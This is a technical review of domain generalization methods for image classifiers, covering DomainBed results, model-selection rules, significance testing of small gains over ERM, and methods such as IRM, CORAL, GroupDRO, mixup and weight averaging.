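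Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. For example, invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty to the loss, and DomainBed draws the weight of that penalty from between 0.1 and 100,000. With a tiny weight, IRM is almost the same as empirical risk minimization (ERM). Saying that a classifier was trained with IRM therefore doesn't identify it without also saying how the weight was chosen. Any way of choosing the weight involves a guess about how the new domain relates to the old ones.

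Colored MNIST, the artificial set of tinted digits, is an example. The shape of the digit predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain, while the colour predicts it 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another, and 10% in the last. When the last domain is the test domain, a network that uses colour scores higher on validation images from the other two than one that uses shape. Training-domain validation therefore selects networks that use colour, and IRM scores 10.1% on the test. Oracle selection raises IRM to 65.2%, but ERM only from 10.0% to 30.0%. So the search did produce IRM networks that mostly ignored colour, but training-domain validation did not select them.

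### What the 2020 study found

The table gives average accuracy over all seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM, 2020 | Best rival, 2020 | ERM, 2021 | Best rival, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 66.6 | 67.5 (CORAL) |
| Cross-validation | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 63.2 | 65.0 (CORAL) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 68.7 | 69.2 (CORAL) |

CORAL and MMD both train a network so that its features have similar distributions in all the training domains, but neither does much better than ERM. Papers in the field had been reporting steady gains, yet in 2020 ERM also beat the best previously published averages on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and a set of rotated digits.

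By 2021 that last claim had to be qualified, because a method called RSC had a published accuracy of 87.8% on PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran RSC under their own protocol and got 85.2%, against 85.5% for ERM. Their 2021 paper also states that no method beats ERM by more than one point under any selection rule. This holds for two of the three rules, but in the paper's own results CORAL leads by 1.8 points with cross-validation.

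Colored MNIST, one of the seven datasets, accounts for 2.5 of the 3.2 points in ERM's drop from 67.0 to 63.8 under cross-validation. ERM's accuracy on it fell from 52.0% to 34.2%, probably because Colored MNIST has only three domains. With one held out for the test, cross-validation trains on a single domain and checks on the other. If one of those two has the reversed colours, any network that learned colour fails the check, and cross-validation favours settings that barely learned anything. Consistent with this, ERM's accuracy on the two ordinary domains fell from about 73% to about 46%, which is roughly chance. On the five natural-image datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.9 points on average.

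The oracle's gain also comes mostly from two datasets, Colored MNIST and the camera-trap images of Terra Incognita, where ERM's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%. The searches had produced networks that worked better on the new camera sites, but validation on familiar sites did not select them.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, think DomainBed's preference for training-domain validation is a mistake. If domains are independent draws from a distribution, accuracy on spare images from a familiar domain is too optimistic about a new domain, while accuracy on a left-out domain is an unbiased estimate. They back this with a bound built from the quantity

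$$B(k)=2\mathcal{R}_k(\mathcal{F})+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2k)},$$

where $\mathcal{R}_k$ measures how easily the class of classifiers $\mathcal{F}$ can fit random noise on $k$ examples. For $n$ training domains of $m$ images each and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected risk in a new domain exceeds the average training loss by at most $B(mn)+B(n)$, with probability at least $1-2\delta$. More images per domain shrink $B(mn)$, but $B(n)$ shrinks only when $n$ grows. A flexible classifier can therefore overfit the training *domains* however many images they contain, and the right amount of regularization is greater than validation on familiar domains would suggest. In experiments with linear classifiers on fixed features, where they could control flexibility precisely, choosing by left-out domains worked better.

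The bound gives no usable number for PACS, because with three training domains and $\delta=0.05$ the square-root term in $B(3)$ alone is about 2.35, and the loss can't exceed 1. The linear experiments are better evidence, and they may be compatible with the DomainBed results, because a search over 20 settings is noisy. In 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran ERM on PACS with 100 settings, and the advantage of training-domain validation shrank from 2.5 points to 0.8. For a large network and three training domains, training-domain validation still looks like the sensible default, mainly because it takes little compute. With dozens of camera sites, it would make more sense to keep some whole sites for validation.

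### What a PACS average hides

With training-domain validation, ERM scores 88.1% on paintings, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photographs and 79.1% on sketches. The average is

$$\frac{88.1+78.0+97.8+79.1}{4}\approx 85.7.$$

No domain except perhaps the paintings has an accuracy near the 85.7% average, and the best and worst domains are 20 points apart. The average also gives the 1,670 photographs as much weight as the 3,929 sketches. Weighting every image equally would lower it to 83.8%.

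*DGSAM* reports the standard deviation across test domains next to the average, which is an easy improvement. For the four ERM scores, the standard deviation is about 9 points. It measures how much scores differ between domains, so it isn't an error bar, and a one-point gain in every domain would leave it unchanged. Publishing all four scores is better still, because readers can then compare two methods domain by domain.

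### Is a one-point gain real?

DomainBed reports each score as a mean $m$ with a standard error $s$ over three repetitions. To compare methods A and B, divide the gap by its own standard error:

$$t=\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}.$$

With three repetitions each, $t$ has to exceed roughly 2.8 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the two standard errors are equal, a one-point gain is significant only when both are below about 0.25 points. Here are three gaps from the 2021 results, with training-domain validation.

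| Dataset | ERM | Rival | Gap | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 ± 0.2 | CORAL, 86.2 ± 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 46.1 ± 1.8 | SagNet, 48.6 ± 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 ± 0.3 | CORAL, 68.7 ± 0.3 | 2.2 | 5.2 |

The largest gap, on the camera-trap dataset, has the weakest support because ERM's score there varied so much between repetitions. Only the Office-Home gap passes. Thirteen rivals on seven datasets make 91 comparisons, so a few should pass by chance. But CORAL's advantage on Office-Home is probably real, because it also led ERM there in 2020, and it led under all three selection rules both times. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM in average accuracy across all the datasets.

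A standard error from three repetitions is only a rough estimate. ERM scored 88.1 ± 0.1 on the PACS paintings in 2020 and 84.7 ± 0.4 in the same test suite in 2021. If those error bars were accurate, a 3.4-point difference would be nearly impossible, so either something in the software changed or the ±0.1 was a fluke. MMD's score on DomainNet went from 39.4 ± 0.8 to 23.4 ± 9.5, which would fit two normal runs and one that collapsed, and a mean summarizes such results poorly.

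More repetitions show how a method would do on these four domains if someone ran the experiment again, but a claim about unseen domains in general needs many domains. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (Gupta and Sethi, 2026) reports four seeds on each of four test domains per dataset, but it doesn't count these runs as 16 independent observations, because all four sketch runs use the same sketches. If a method happens to suit sketches, its scores will be higher in all four of those runs.

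Instead they average over seeds first, which leaves four differences per dataset, and apply a sign-flip test. If the method made no difference, each domain's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the 16 possible patterns of signs would be equally likely. The most extreme outcome, with all four differences pointing the same way, has a two-sided probability of

$$p=\frac{2}{2^4}=0.125.$$

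By this test, a result on PACS alone can never be significant at the 5% level, however large the gain. At least six domains are needed, because the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. DomainNet is the only natural-image dataset in DomainBed with six domains.

Their main comparison applies the same test to the averages of four datasets. The method they were testing, which rescales a network's features by a learned number for each training domain, scored 1.61 points below ERM and did worse on all four datasets. That again gives $p=0.125$, so they don't claim a difference. This standard is strict, and a reader can reasonably decide against using the method based on these results.

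To show that two methods are equally good, you have to name a margin and show that the gap lies inside it; the lack of a significant difference isn't enough. Gupta and Sethi did this for a side question, whether separate numbers for each training domain do better than one shared number. The gap was −0.13 points, with a 90% interval from −0.43 to 0.17, well inside their margin of one point. They disclose that they chose the margin while revising the paper, after seeing the original results. When they used the last checkpoint instead of the selected one, the interval reached −1.13, so the result no longer showed equivalence.

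### How the protocol goes wrong

| Mistake | How it shows in a paper |
|---|---|
| Unequal tuning | A search for the new method, default or copied settings for ERM, or no mention of how many settings anyone tried |
| Error bars over seeds only | One hyperparameter search, then "mean over three seeds" |
| Early stopping on the test domain | No rule for choosing the checkpoint, or a plot of test accuracy during training whose peak matches the reported score |
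| Oracle scores beside ordinary ones | "Test-domain validation" in an appendix, baselines from a table that used training-domain validation |
| Scores from another backbone | Baseline rows identical to an older paper's, and no ERM row for the new network |

A new method can easily appear to outperform ERM if the ERM baseline is poorly tuned. *ERM++* (2023) improves on standard ERM by over 5% on five multi-source datasets by using the training data better, choosing better model parameters and regularizing the weights. It also beats the best specialized methods of its time. Researchers who tune their own method this carefully but leave ERM at its defaults could wrongly credit a gain from tuning to the method itself.

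Giving every method the same small tuning budget doesn't make a comparison completely fair, because some methods are harder to tune than others. *Moment Alignment* (2025) draws 5 settings per method instead of the 20 that DomainBed recommends, to save computing time, and argues that the limit is fair because it applies to all methods. If only a tenth of a method's settings work well, 5 random draws have a 41% chance of including at least one of them, while 20 draws have an 88% chance. The smaller budget therefore hurts this method more than one that works with almost any setting.

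*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chooses one configuration by validation accuracy on PACS and keeps it for every dataset and network, on the grounds that extensive tuning may bias benchmarks. This probably lowers accuracy somewhat on VLCS and Terra Incognita, as the paper acknowledges, but it makes those scores easier to trust.

Checking accuracy on the test domain at 25 points during training and reporting the best inflates the result, because it takes the maximum of 25 noisy numbers. If the noise were independent between checks and had a standard deviation of one point, the inflation would average about two points. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the true inflation is smaller, but a typical claimed gain isn't much bigger than it. Choosing the checkpoint using training-domain images is legitimate and still useful. In Gupta and Sethi's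 runs, the checkpoint chosen this way beat the final one in 20 of 24 combinations of training condition and dataset, by 0.97 points on average.

Trying more settings also raises oracle scores. In the 2021 rerun of ERM on PACS, increasing the number of settings from 20 to 100 barely changed the score under training-domain validation (85.5% and 85.2%) but raised the oracle score from 86.7% to 88.0%. An oracle score therefore means little unless the number of test-domain evaluations used to select the model is reported with it.

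Some researchers openly use oracle selection. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) follows the 20-setting search and then selects on the test domain, with only two repetitions, which raises the threshold for $t$ from about 2.8 to 4.3. *Moment Alignment* defends oracle selection as more realistic, since hardly anyone deploys a classifier without checking it on at least a few images from the new domain. That's true, and a hospital should certainly run such a check, but the check can only accept or reject a finished classifier, whereas oracle selection uses the labels to build it. Anyone who has those labels could also train on them, so the fair comparison is with ERM trained on the same extra images. To its credit, *Moment Alignment* also reports scores under training-domain validation.

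*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that test information can also leak in more subtly, through the hyperparameter search space, even under DomainBed's protocol. A researcher who narrows the search ranges after seeing test scores has used the test domain for selection without using oracle model selection.

**Scores from another backbone.** In the 2021 study, replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's average by 3.7 points, several times any rival method's lead over ERM. *CrossFlowDG* (Kritikos, Spanos and Voulodimos, 2026) reports 58.0% on Terra Incognita with VMamba-T, a newer kind of network. That is 1.9 points above the best earlier method on VMamba-T, which has 56.1%. The gap to the best ResNet-50 method in the table, at 52.1%, is 5.9 points, but that comparison also changes the network. The ResNet-50 rows for GroupDRO, SagNet and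 others match the 2021 DomainBed figures to the decimal. *CrossFlowDG* groups the rows by network and quotes the smaller gain. However, the table has no row for ordinary training of VMamba-T, so readers can't tell how much of the 58.0% comes from the network alone.

Baseline scores for the same architecture can differ between papers. ERM with a ResNet-50 scores 66.5% on Office-Home in the 2021 study and 70.2% in Gupta and Sethi's, which uses newer pretrained weights and a somewhat different training procedure. Comparing a new method that uses the newer weights with the 2021 baseline would overstate the method's improvement by almost four points.

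Readers of a paper can't easily spot differences between the code used to train a method and the code used to train its baseline. Gupta and Sethi ran a control that kept their method's training loop but turned the method off, using a constant scale and no extra loss terms. The control scored about 1.7 points below DomainBed's ERM, as did the full method. Among other differences, their loop updated the network's normalization statistics six times per step, while ERM updates them once. They also found that a bug had kept one of the method's loss terms at zero throughout. Without the control, they might have blamed the idea for a deficit that seems to come from the training loop. Differences in the code could also produce a gain of 1.7 points.

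### Has the finding about ERM held up?

On the standard image benchmarks, with equal networks and equal tuning, specialized methods still rarely beat ERM by much. The evidence never quite supported the broader claim that nothing beats ERM, and in 2021 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommended either ERM or CORAL. They also stressed that a negative result like this holds only for the setting in which it was tested.

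Gupta and Sethi's 2026 result fits the narrow version, but it covers only one method, which has known defects. Jeon and colleagues' result in favour of simple data augmentation isn't evidence against DomainBed's ERM, which already trains on randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured images.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* is the closest thing to a new DomainBed, though it covers inputs that combine several signals, such as video and sound. It compares ERM with eight specialized methods. The researchers trained 7,402 networks on 95 cross-domain tasks. For each method and dataset, they tried the default setting and ten random ones, chose the best by training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more seeds. They conclude that specialized methods offer only marginal gains over ERM, but their results are less uniform than that conclusion suggests.

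| Task, with several training domains | ERM | Best rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment in video clips | 65.6 | MOOSA, 66.6 | 1.0 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9 | MOOSA, 71.0 | 2.0 |
| Kitchen actions (video and sound) | 59.8 | MBCD, 64.9 | 5.1 |
| Faults in motors (vibration and sound) | 69.9 | MOOSA, 78.2 | 8.3 |

Eight points is more than a marginal difference. MOOSA, which adds self-supervised tasks such as jigsaw puzzles to the training, beats ERM's mean accuracy in all ten of the study's comparisons with several training domains, counting each combination of signals separately. Those comparisons share a lot of data, and the researchers didn't repeat the hyperparameter search, so a lucky search could have affected the results. Still, no rival to ERM had as good a record in DomainBed. The study's claim that rankings don't carry over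 between tasks is better supported. MBCD has the best score on the kitchen videos with sound and the worst on the motors, where it falls below ERM.

None of these tasks is still-image classification, so the study can't overturn the DomainBed result for PACS or Terra Incognita. But it weakens the assumption that every careful comparison will give the same result.

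## Training methods meant to help on unseen domains

Each training method can only be expected to help where its assumption about new domains holds. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* sorts the methods into domain alignment, meta-learning, data augmentation and regularization. Meta-learning uses some training domains as stand-ins for test domains and looks for weight updates that lower the loss on them as well as on the other training domains. Its best-known method, MLDG, averaged 63.6% accuracy on DomainBed's five natural-image datasets in 2021, against 63.3% for ERM. The other three families have more variants and more supporting evidence.

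### Making the training domains look alike

If a network's features look the same for photographs and paintings, a classifier trained on those features may also work on sketches. CORAL (short for correlation alignment) turns this hope into a penalty. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define it for two domains as

$$\ell_{\text{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the covariance matrices of the network's $d$ features in each domain, and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. The training loss is the classification loss plus $\lambda\,\ell_{\text{CORAL}}$. The penalty would be useless alone, because a network could make it zero by mapping every image to the same point. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching*, describe CORAL as matching means as well as variances, and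 the version in DomainBed does both, for every pair of training domains.

Sun and Saenko designed the penalty for domain adaptation, with $C_2$ computed from unlabelled test images. It raised average accuracy on a benchmark of office objects from 70.1% to 72.1%. Domain generalization provides no test images to match, so CORAL can only make the training domains resemble each other. It also doesn't measure differences that don't show up in means and covariances, a limit that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges.

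Domain-adversarial training (DANN) matches features more thoroughly. A second classifier tries to guess the domain from the features, and the feature extractor learns to make that guess harder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives the update for the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ as

$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial\theta_f}\right),$$

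where $L_y$ is the loss on the image labels, $L_d$ is the domain classifier's loss and $\mu$ is the learning rate. The minus sign before $\lambda$ does the work. In code, a "gradient reversal layer" passes features forward unchanged and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

The method comes from a theorem that bounds a classifier's error in a second domain by the sum of its error in the first, a distance between the two domains, the lowest combined error that any single classifier could reach on both, and terms for sample size. The paper estimates the distance as $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the domain classifier's error rate, so the estimate is 0 when that classifier does no better than a coin toss. But the theorem only covers a domain whose images were used in the matching, so a classifier trained by matching photographs to paintings has no guarantee on sketches.

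Matching can also do harm when domains contain the classes in different proportions. Suppose deer make up 80% of the pictures at one camera and 20% at another, and training gives both cameras identical feature distributions. The classifier must then predict "deer" at the same rate $q$ at both. Its error is at least $|0.8-q|$ at the first camera and $|q-0.2|$ at the second, so it averages at least 30% however good the network is. MMD, which matches whole feature distributions, scored 42.2% on Terra Incognita in 2021 against 46.1% for ERM, possibly for this reason. But DANN, which should have the same problem, scored 46.7%, and none of these gaps is large compared with the variation between repetitions.

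### Asking for one classifier that is best everywhere

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) allows the features to differ between domains, but requires the same final classifier to be the best one in each. Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write the goal for features $\Phi$ and classifier $\beta$ as

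$$\min_{\Phi,\beta}\sum_d R^d(\beta\circ\Phi)\quad\text{with}\quad\beta\in\arg\min_{\bar\beta}R^d(\bar\beta\circ\Phi)\ \text{for every }d.$$

This is too hard to solve directly, so in practice people use a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_f\sum_d\left[R^d(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^d(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

Here $f$ is the network's score before it becomes a probability. The penalty measures whether the loss in one domain would fall if every score were a little larger or smaller.

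Colored MNIST shows how this works. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so the ideal score for a colour-based prediction is $\ln 9\approx2.2$ in the first and $\ln 4\approx1.4$ in the second. No single score is ideal in both, so the penalty is positive. Shape predicts the label 75% of the time in each domain, so $\ln 3\approx1.1$ is ideal in both and the penalty is zero. However, a colour classifier fitted to the pooled data has a penalty of only about 0.0075 per domain and an average loss of 0.42, while a shape classifier has a loss of 0.56. The shape classifier therefore has the lower penalised loss only if the penalty weight $\lambda$ exceeds about 19. This helps explain why DomainBed searches such a wide range of weights and why the choice of weight matters so much.

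Xin and colleagues cite two theoretical results against IRMv1. Kamath and colleagues found simple problems where it fails badly even though the original IRM objective would work, and Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that it may rely on features of the environment if there are too few training domains. Xin and colleagues also cite Ye and colleagues' distinction between correlation shift and diversity shift. In a correlation shift, an irrelevant feature keeps its old values but its link to the label changes, like the colours in Colored MNIST. In a diversity shift, the feature takes new values, as when cartoons give way to sketches. IRM suits correlation shifts, but most image benchmarks contain mainly diversity shifts. Ye and colleagues found that methods good at one kind of shift tend to be bad at the other. Jeon and colleagues tested controlled combinations of shifts and found the opposite,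 so the trade-off isn't settled.

V-REx, a simpler related method, penalizes the variance of the average loss across domains. Nguyen and colleagues instead match the whole distribution of losses, and to save computation they match only the worst domain to the pool of all domains. Comparing losses is easier than comparing thousands of features, but it assumes that a good classifier has about the same loss on every domain. Sketches in PACS may be harder to classify than photographs, in which case the easiest way to equalize the losses is to raise the loss on photographs.

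### Weighting the worst domain

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, aims at the domain with the highest loss:

$$\min_f\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{d=1}^{m}q_d\,R^d(f),\qquad q_d\ge 0,\quad \sum_d q_d=1.$$

A weighted average can't exceed its largest value, so the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the worst domain. Training shifts the weight gradually. Each step multiplies $q_d$ by $\exp(\eta R^d)$, rescales the weights to sum to one, and updates the model with a gradient step on the weighted loss. With $\eta=0.01$ and losses that stay at 1.2 and 0.2, the harder domain's weight relative to the easier one's grows by about 1% per step, or by a factor of 2.7 over a hundred steps.

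GroupDRO's objective protects against any new *mixture* of the training domains, so it suits a subpopulation shift like the one in Waterbirds. That protection doesn't extend to a new domain, such as sketches when the training domains are photographs, paintings and cartoons. The method also stops working once a large network fits its training data perfectly, because all the losses are then near zero. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) found that on Colored MNIST with 25% wrong labels, GroupDRO did better than ERM in a short run but memorized the wrong labels in a run of 20,000 steps.

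GroupDRO doesn't reliably help on new domains, even on the hardest one. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) compares methods on four test domains. GroupDRO averages 77.9%, against 78.6% for ERM, and scores 70.0% on the hardest domain, against 71.1% for ERM.

### Changing what the training images have in common

Data augmentation is easiest to understand as removing features that the classifier shouldn't use. Suppose an image consists of a shape $s$ and a colour $c$, and you replace $c$ with a colour $c'$ drawn at random, without looking at the image or its label. In the new training data,

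$$P(Y\mid s,c')=P(Y\mid s),$$

so knowing the colour can't improve the prediction. Randomly recolouring the digits in Colored MNIST would leave shape as the only cue, which works equally well in every domain. No penalty and no domain labels are needed.

This kind of augmentation requires someone to know which feature to remove. Removing the wrong one destroys useful evidence, because colour distinguishes some species of birds and texture distinguishes some kinds of farmland. The replacement also has to be independent of the label. If an image generator meant to break the link between polar bears and snow keeps drawing them together, it will strengthen that link.

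Mixup blends two training images and their labels,

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j,$$

with $\lambda$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. It assumes that a picture halfway between a dog and a horse should get a prediction halfway between them. Some versions pair images from different domains, which blurs the style of each. But if red goes with one class in both images, it still does in the blend, so mixup doesn't remove a spurious correlation the way random recolouring does.

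AugMix applies several random chains of operations $a_k$, such as rotation or a change in contrast, and averages the results with the original:

$$\tilde x=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_k w_k\,a_k(x).$$

AugMix adds a penalty when the classifier's predictions for a clean image and two augmented versions of it disagree. DeepAugment randomly distorts the weights of an image-to-image network, such as one built for compression, and passes each image through it. Style transfer gives a photograph the texture of a painting but keeps its layout, which pushes a classifier to rely more on shape. Diffusion models can change the whole scene, so they can be used to generate each breed of dog in every kind of place. They are also trained on far more images than any benchmark contains, so their pictures may bring the style of the test domain into the classifier's training.

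*Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) uses images generated by a diffusion model to fine-tune CLIP without erasing its knowledge of domains. According to the paper, naively forcing CLIP to learn domain-invariant features can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what a network learned in pretraining. The proposed method teaches the network to recognize the domain and keeps that information out of the class prediction. The paper reports better accuracy than other fine-tuning methods on test sets far from the training data, and about the same accuracy on closer ones.

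Measured gains from mixup vary by study. On DomainBed's natural images in 2021, it averaged 63.4%, nearly the same as ERM's 63.3%. In the 2026 comparison where GroupDRO did poorly, mixup had the best result of the seven standard methods, with 80.2% on average and 73.1% in the hardest domain. Mixup may help less in DomainBed because ERM already includes basic augmentation there.

### Averaging weights and keeping pretrained features

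A minimum of the training loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Suppose a new domain has the same loss curve as the training domains, but with its minimum a distance $\delta$ away. If the loss rises by $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$ at a distance $\theta$ from the minimum, keeping the old weights adds $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$ to the loss in the new domain. For $\delta=0.1$, this is 0.5 at a sharp minimum with $h=100$ and 0.005 at a flat one with $h=1$. Real loss surfaces may not keep the same shape when they shift. Flatness also depends partly on how the weights are scaled, because multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can change the sharpness without changing any predictions.

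SWAD looks for flat regions by averaging the weights over a stretch of training,

$$\bar\theta=\frac{1}{e-s+1}\sum_{t=s}^{e}\theta_t,$$

where the validation loss decides the start $s$ and the end $e$. Model parameter averaging is simpler and averages the weights from all steps. *ERM++* points out that this also pulls the network back towards its pretrained starting point, since the early weights count too. In its experiments, leaving out the averaging lowered the mean over five datasets from 68.9% to 65.9%, more than leaving out any other component. VLCS was an exception and improved from 78.0% to 79.8%. The paper lists PACS without averaging at 72.3%, but the stated mean only works with 82.3%, so the seventeen-point drop there is probably a misprint.

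Other methods stay near the pretrained network on purpose. The assumption is that its features already suit the test domain better than anything the training domains can teach. MIRO asks that the new features $z$ still allow someone to reconstruct the original features $z_0$. It does so with the penalty

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\det\Sigma(z)+(z_0-\mu(z))^\top\Sigma(z)^{-1}(z_0-\mu(z))\right],$$

where $\mu(z)$ is a learned prediction of $z_0$ and $\Sigma(z)$ is its estimated uncertainty. Linear probing before fine-tuning addresses a more mundane problem. A classifier for new classes starts with random weights and sends large, noisy gradients into the pretrained layers. Training only the last layer for a few hundred steps first avoids most of that damage.

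CLIPood fine-tunes CLIP and keeps matching images to text descriptions of the classes, with wider margins between classes whose descriptions differ more. It also averages weights as

$$\bar\theta=\frac{\sum_t\alpha_t\theta_t}{\sum_t\alpha_t},$$

with $\alpha_t$ taken from a U-shaped beta distribution over the course of training, so the original CLIP and the final network count most. All of these methods have little to preserve when the task is unlike anything in pretraining.

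*ERM++* gives the following averages for a ResNet-50 on PACS, VLCS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and DomainNet.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | 64.2 |
| CORAL | 64.5 |
| MIRO | 65.9 |
| SWAD | 66.9 |
| CORAL and SWAD | 67.3 |
| MIRO and SWAD | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | 68.9 |
| ERM++ and MIRO | 69.4 |

The CORAL row repeats the 2021 DomainBed scores, while the ERM row comes from a later and better run, so the table understates CORAL's original lead over ERM of about 1.2 points. Weight averaging still gains more than any alignment method. ERM++ combines weight averaging with longer training, a second round of training that includes the validation images, a short linear probe, and weights pretrained with AugMix. MIRO adds 1.7 points to ordinary ERM but only 0.5 to ERM++, which suggests that careful tuning already provides much of MIRO's benefit.

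Keeping pretrained features matters more for transformers trained on web data. Plain fine-tuning of a CLIP transformer averages 61.1%, below the 69.0% that *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* reports for CLIP with no further training. MIRO raises the fine-tuned result to 73.7%. A new method for CLIP can therefore beat plain fine-tuning ("ERM") by more than ten points just by preserving more of the pretrained features.

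### Why the gains over ERM are usually small

Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, attribute poor performance on new domains to the penalties added in training. A penalty may shrink the gap between the error in the training domains and the error in a new domain, yet raise the training error by more, so that the error in the new domain increases. In the original *WILDS* results, CORAL had a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine tasks, but it also did worse than ERM on new data on seven of the nine.

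They fix this by reducing the penalty only among solutions that already minimize the training loss. Each update may differ from the ordinary ERM gradient by at most $D/\sqrt t$ at time $t$, so the updates can sacrifice less and less accuracy for alignment as training proceeds. The table gives results on familiar and new domains for their three image classification tasks. The iWildCam scores are F1 scores averaged over species, and the FMoW scores are accuracies in the worst region.

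| Task | ERM, familiar / new | CORAL, familiar / new | Constrained CORAL, familiar / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 / 31.0 | 43.5 / 32.8 | 48.1 / 34.6 |
| FMoW | 58.3 / 32.8 | 55.0 / 31.0 | 56.0 / 33.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 / 70.3 | 95.4 / 59.5 | 95.5 / 75.2 |

On the first two tasks, CORAL lowered accuracy on familiar domains, as the explanation predicts, and the constraint recovered some or all of the loss. The Camelyon17 result doesn't fit this explanation, because CORAL already scored higher than ERM at the familiar hospitals and the constraint barely changed its score there, yet accuracy at the new hospital rose by almost 16 points. Something other than a better fit to the familiar hospitals must have caused that gain. Sener and Koltun count six wins over ERM in seven tasks, but their results show five, because constrained CORAL is 0.1 points behind on Amazon reviews.

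On DomainBed, the constraint raises CORAL's accuracy from 67.5% to 68.2% and V-REx's from 65.6% to 67.7%, compared with 66.6% for ERM. Excess training error therefore explains some of these methods' disappointing results, but it can't explain all of them. Sener and Koltun also acknowledge that the constraint has a limit. If a misleading feature lowers the training error, as colour does in Colored MNIST, a classifier that ignores the feature must have a higher training error.

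Li, Gouk and Hospedales argue more broadly that every method is just a way of setting the balance between fitting the data and keeping the classifier simple. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the best regularization strength was higher for new domains than for familiar ones on all six datasets. Using left-out domains to choose the strength raised accuracy from 38.8% to 45.4% on Terra Incognita and from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS, but made no real difference on VLCS.

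They then trained small two-layer networks on frozen ResNet-18 features with ERM and seven other methods, using five random settings for each, and measured each trained network's complexity from the size of its weights. Accuracy in new domains was more closely related to complexity than to the method. Checkpoints saved every 300 steps from an ordinary ERM run covered a similar range of accuracy over the same range of complexity. This fits the success of weight averaging and linear probing, both of which limit a network's complexity. However, the result is a correlation from small networks, and the theory has no good measure of complexity for a fully fine-tuned ResNet-50. *ERM++* also gains half a point by training for longer, which normally makes a network more complex.

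*Understanding Domain Generalization* looks at wrong labels. Take $n$ training images, of which a fraction $\gamma$ follow a spurious feature and a fraction $\eta$ have randomly flipped labels. To fit everything, a classifier based on the true feature has to memorize $\eta n$ images. One based on the spurious feature has to memorize $(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)n+\gamma\eta n$, so its extra burden is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

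With $n=1000$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this is 10 images if the labels are clean and 5 if a quarter are wrong. Gradient descent favours solutions with small weights, and memorizing takes large weights, so label noise weakens the bias towards the true feature. IRM makes memorizing harder because its penalty reverses the gradient once the network becomes too confident about an example.

The prediction holds on Colored MNIST, where ERM keeps up with IRM and V-REx when the added noise is near zero and falls well behind as it grows. Noise therefore helps explain why IRM does well on that dataset. The prediction fails on real images. With 25% wrong labels on PACS, ERM scores 74.5%, V-REx 73.5% and IRM 71.0%. On Waterbirds, 10% wrong labels lower the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 86.7% to 61.4% and that of IRM from 87.0% to 58.8%. The researchers used oracle selection on the PACS test domains, which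 if anything should have helped IRM, judging by its jump on Colored MNIST under that rule. They suggest that pretrained networks need too few training steps to memorize much, and that in real images the spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the true one.

### Recent methods and the baseline problem

Cho, Kim and Kim (2025), in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization*, change the optimizer and leave the loss alone. Their method, GENIE, starts from the ratio

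$$R=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{test}}]}{\mathbb{E}[\Delta L_{\text{train}}]},$$

which compares how much a single update reduces the loss on fresh data and on training data. To stop a few weights from dominating, GENIE multiplies the gradient of weight $j$ by

$$p_j=\frac{r_j+1/n}{\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]},$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient, $r_j$ is its squared mean divided by its variance, and $n$ is the number of samples. Weights whose gradients agree across examples take larger steps. The optimizer also adds noise and randomly skips some updates. In the theory, the fresh data come from the *same* distribution as the training data, so a high ratio doesn't by itself imply anything about a new domain.

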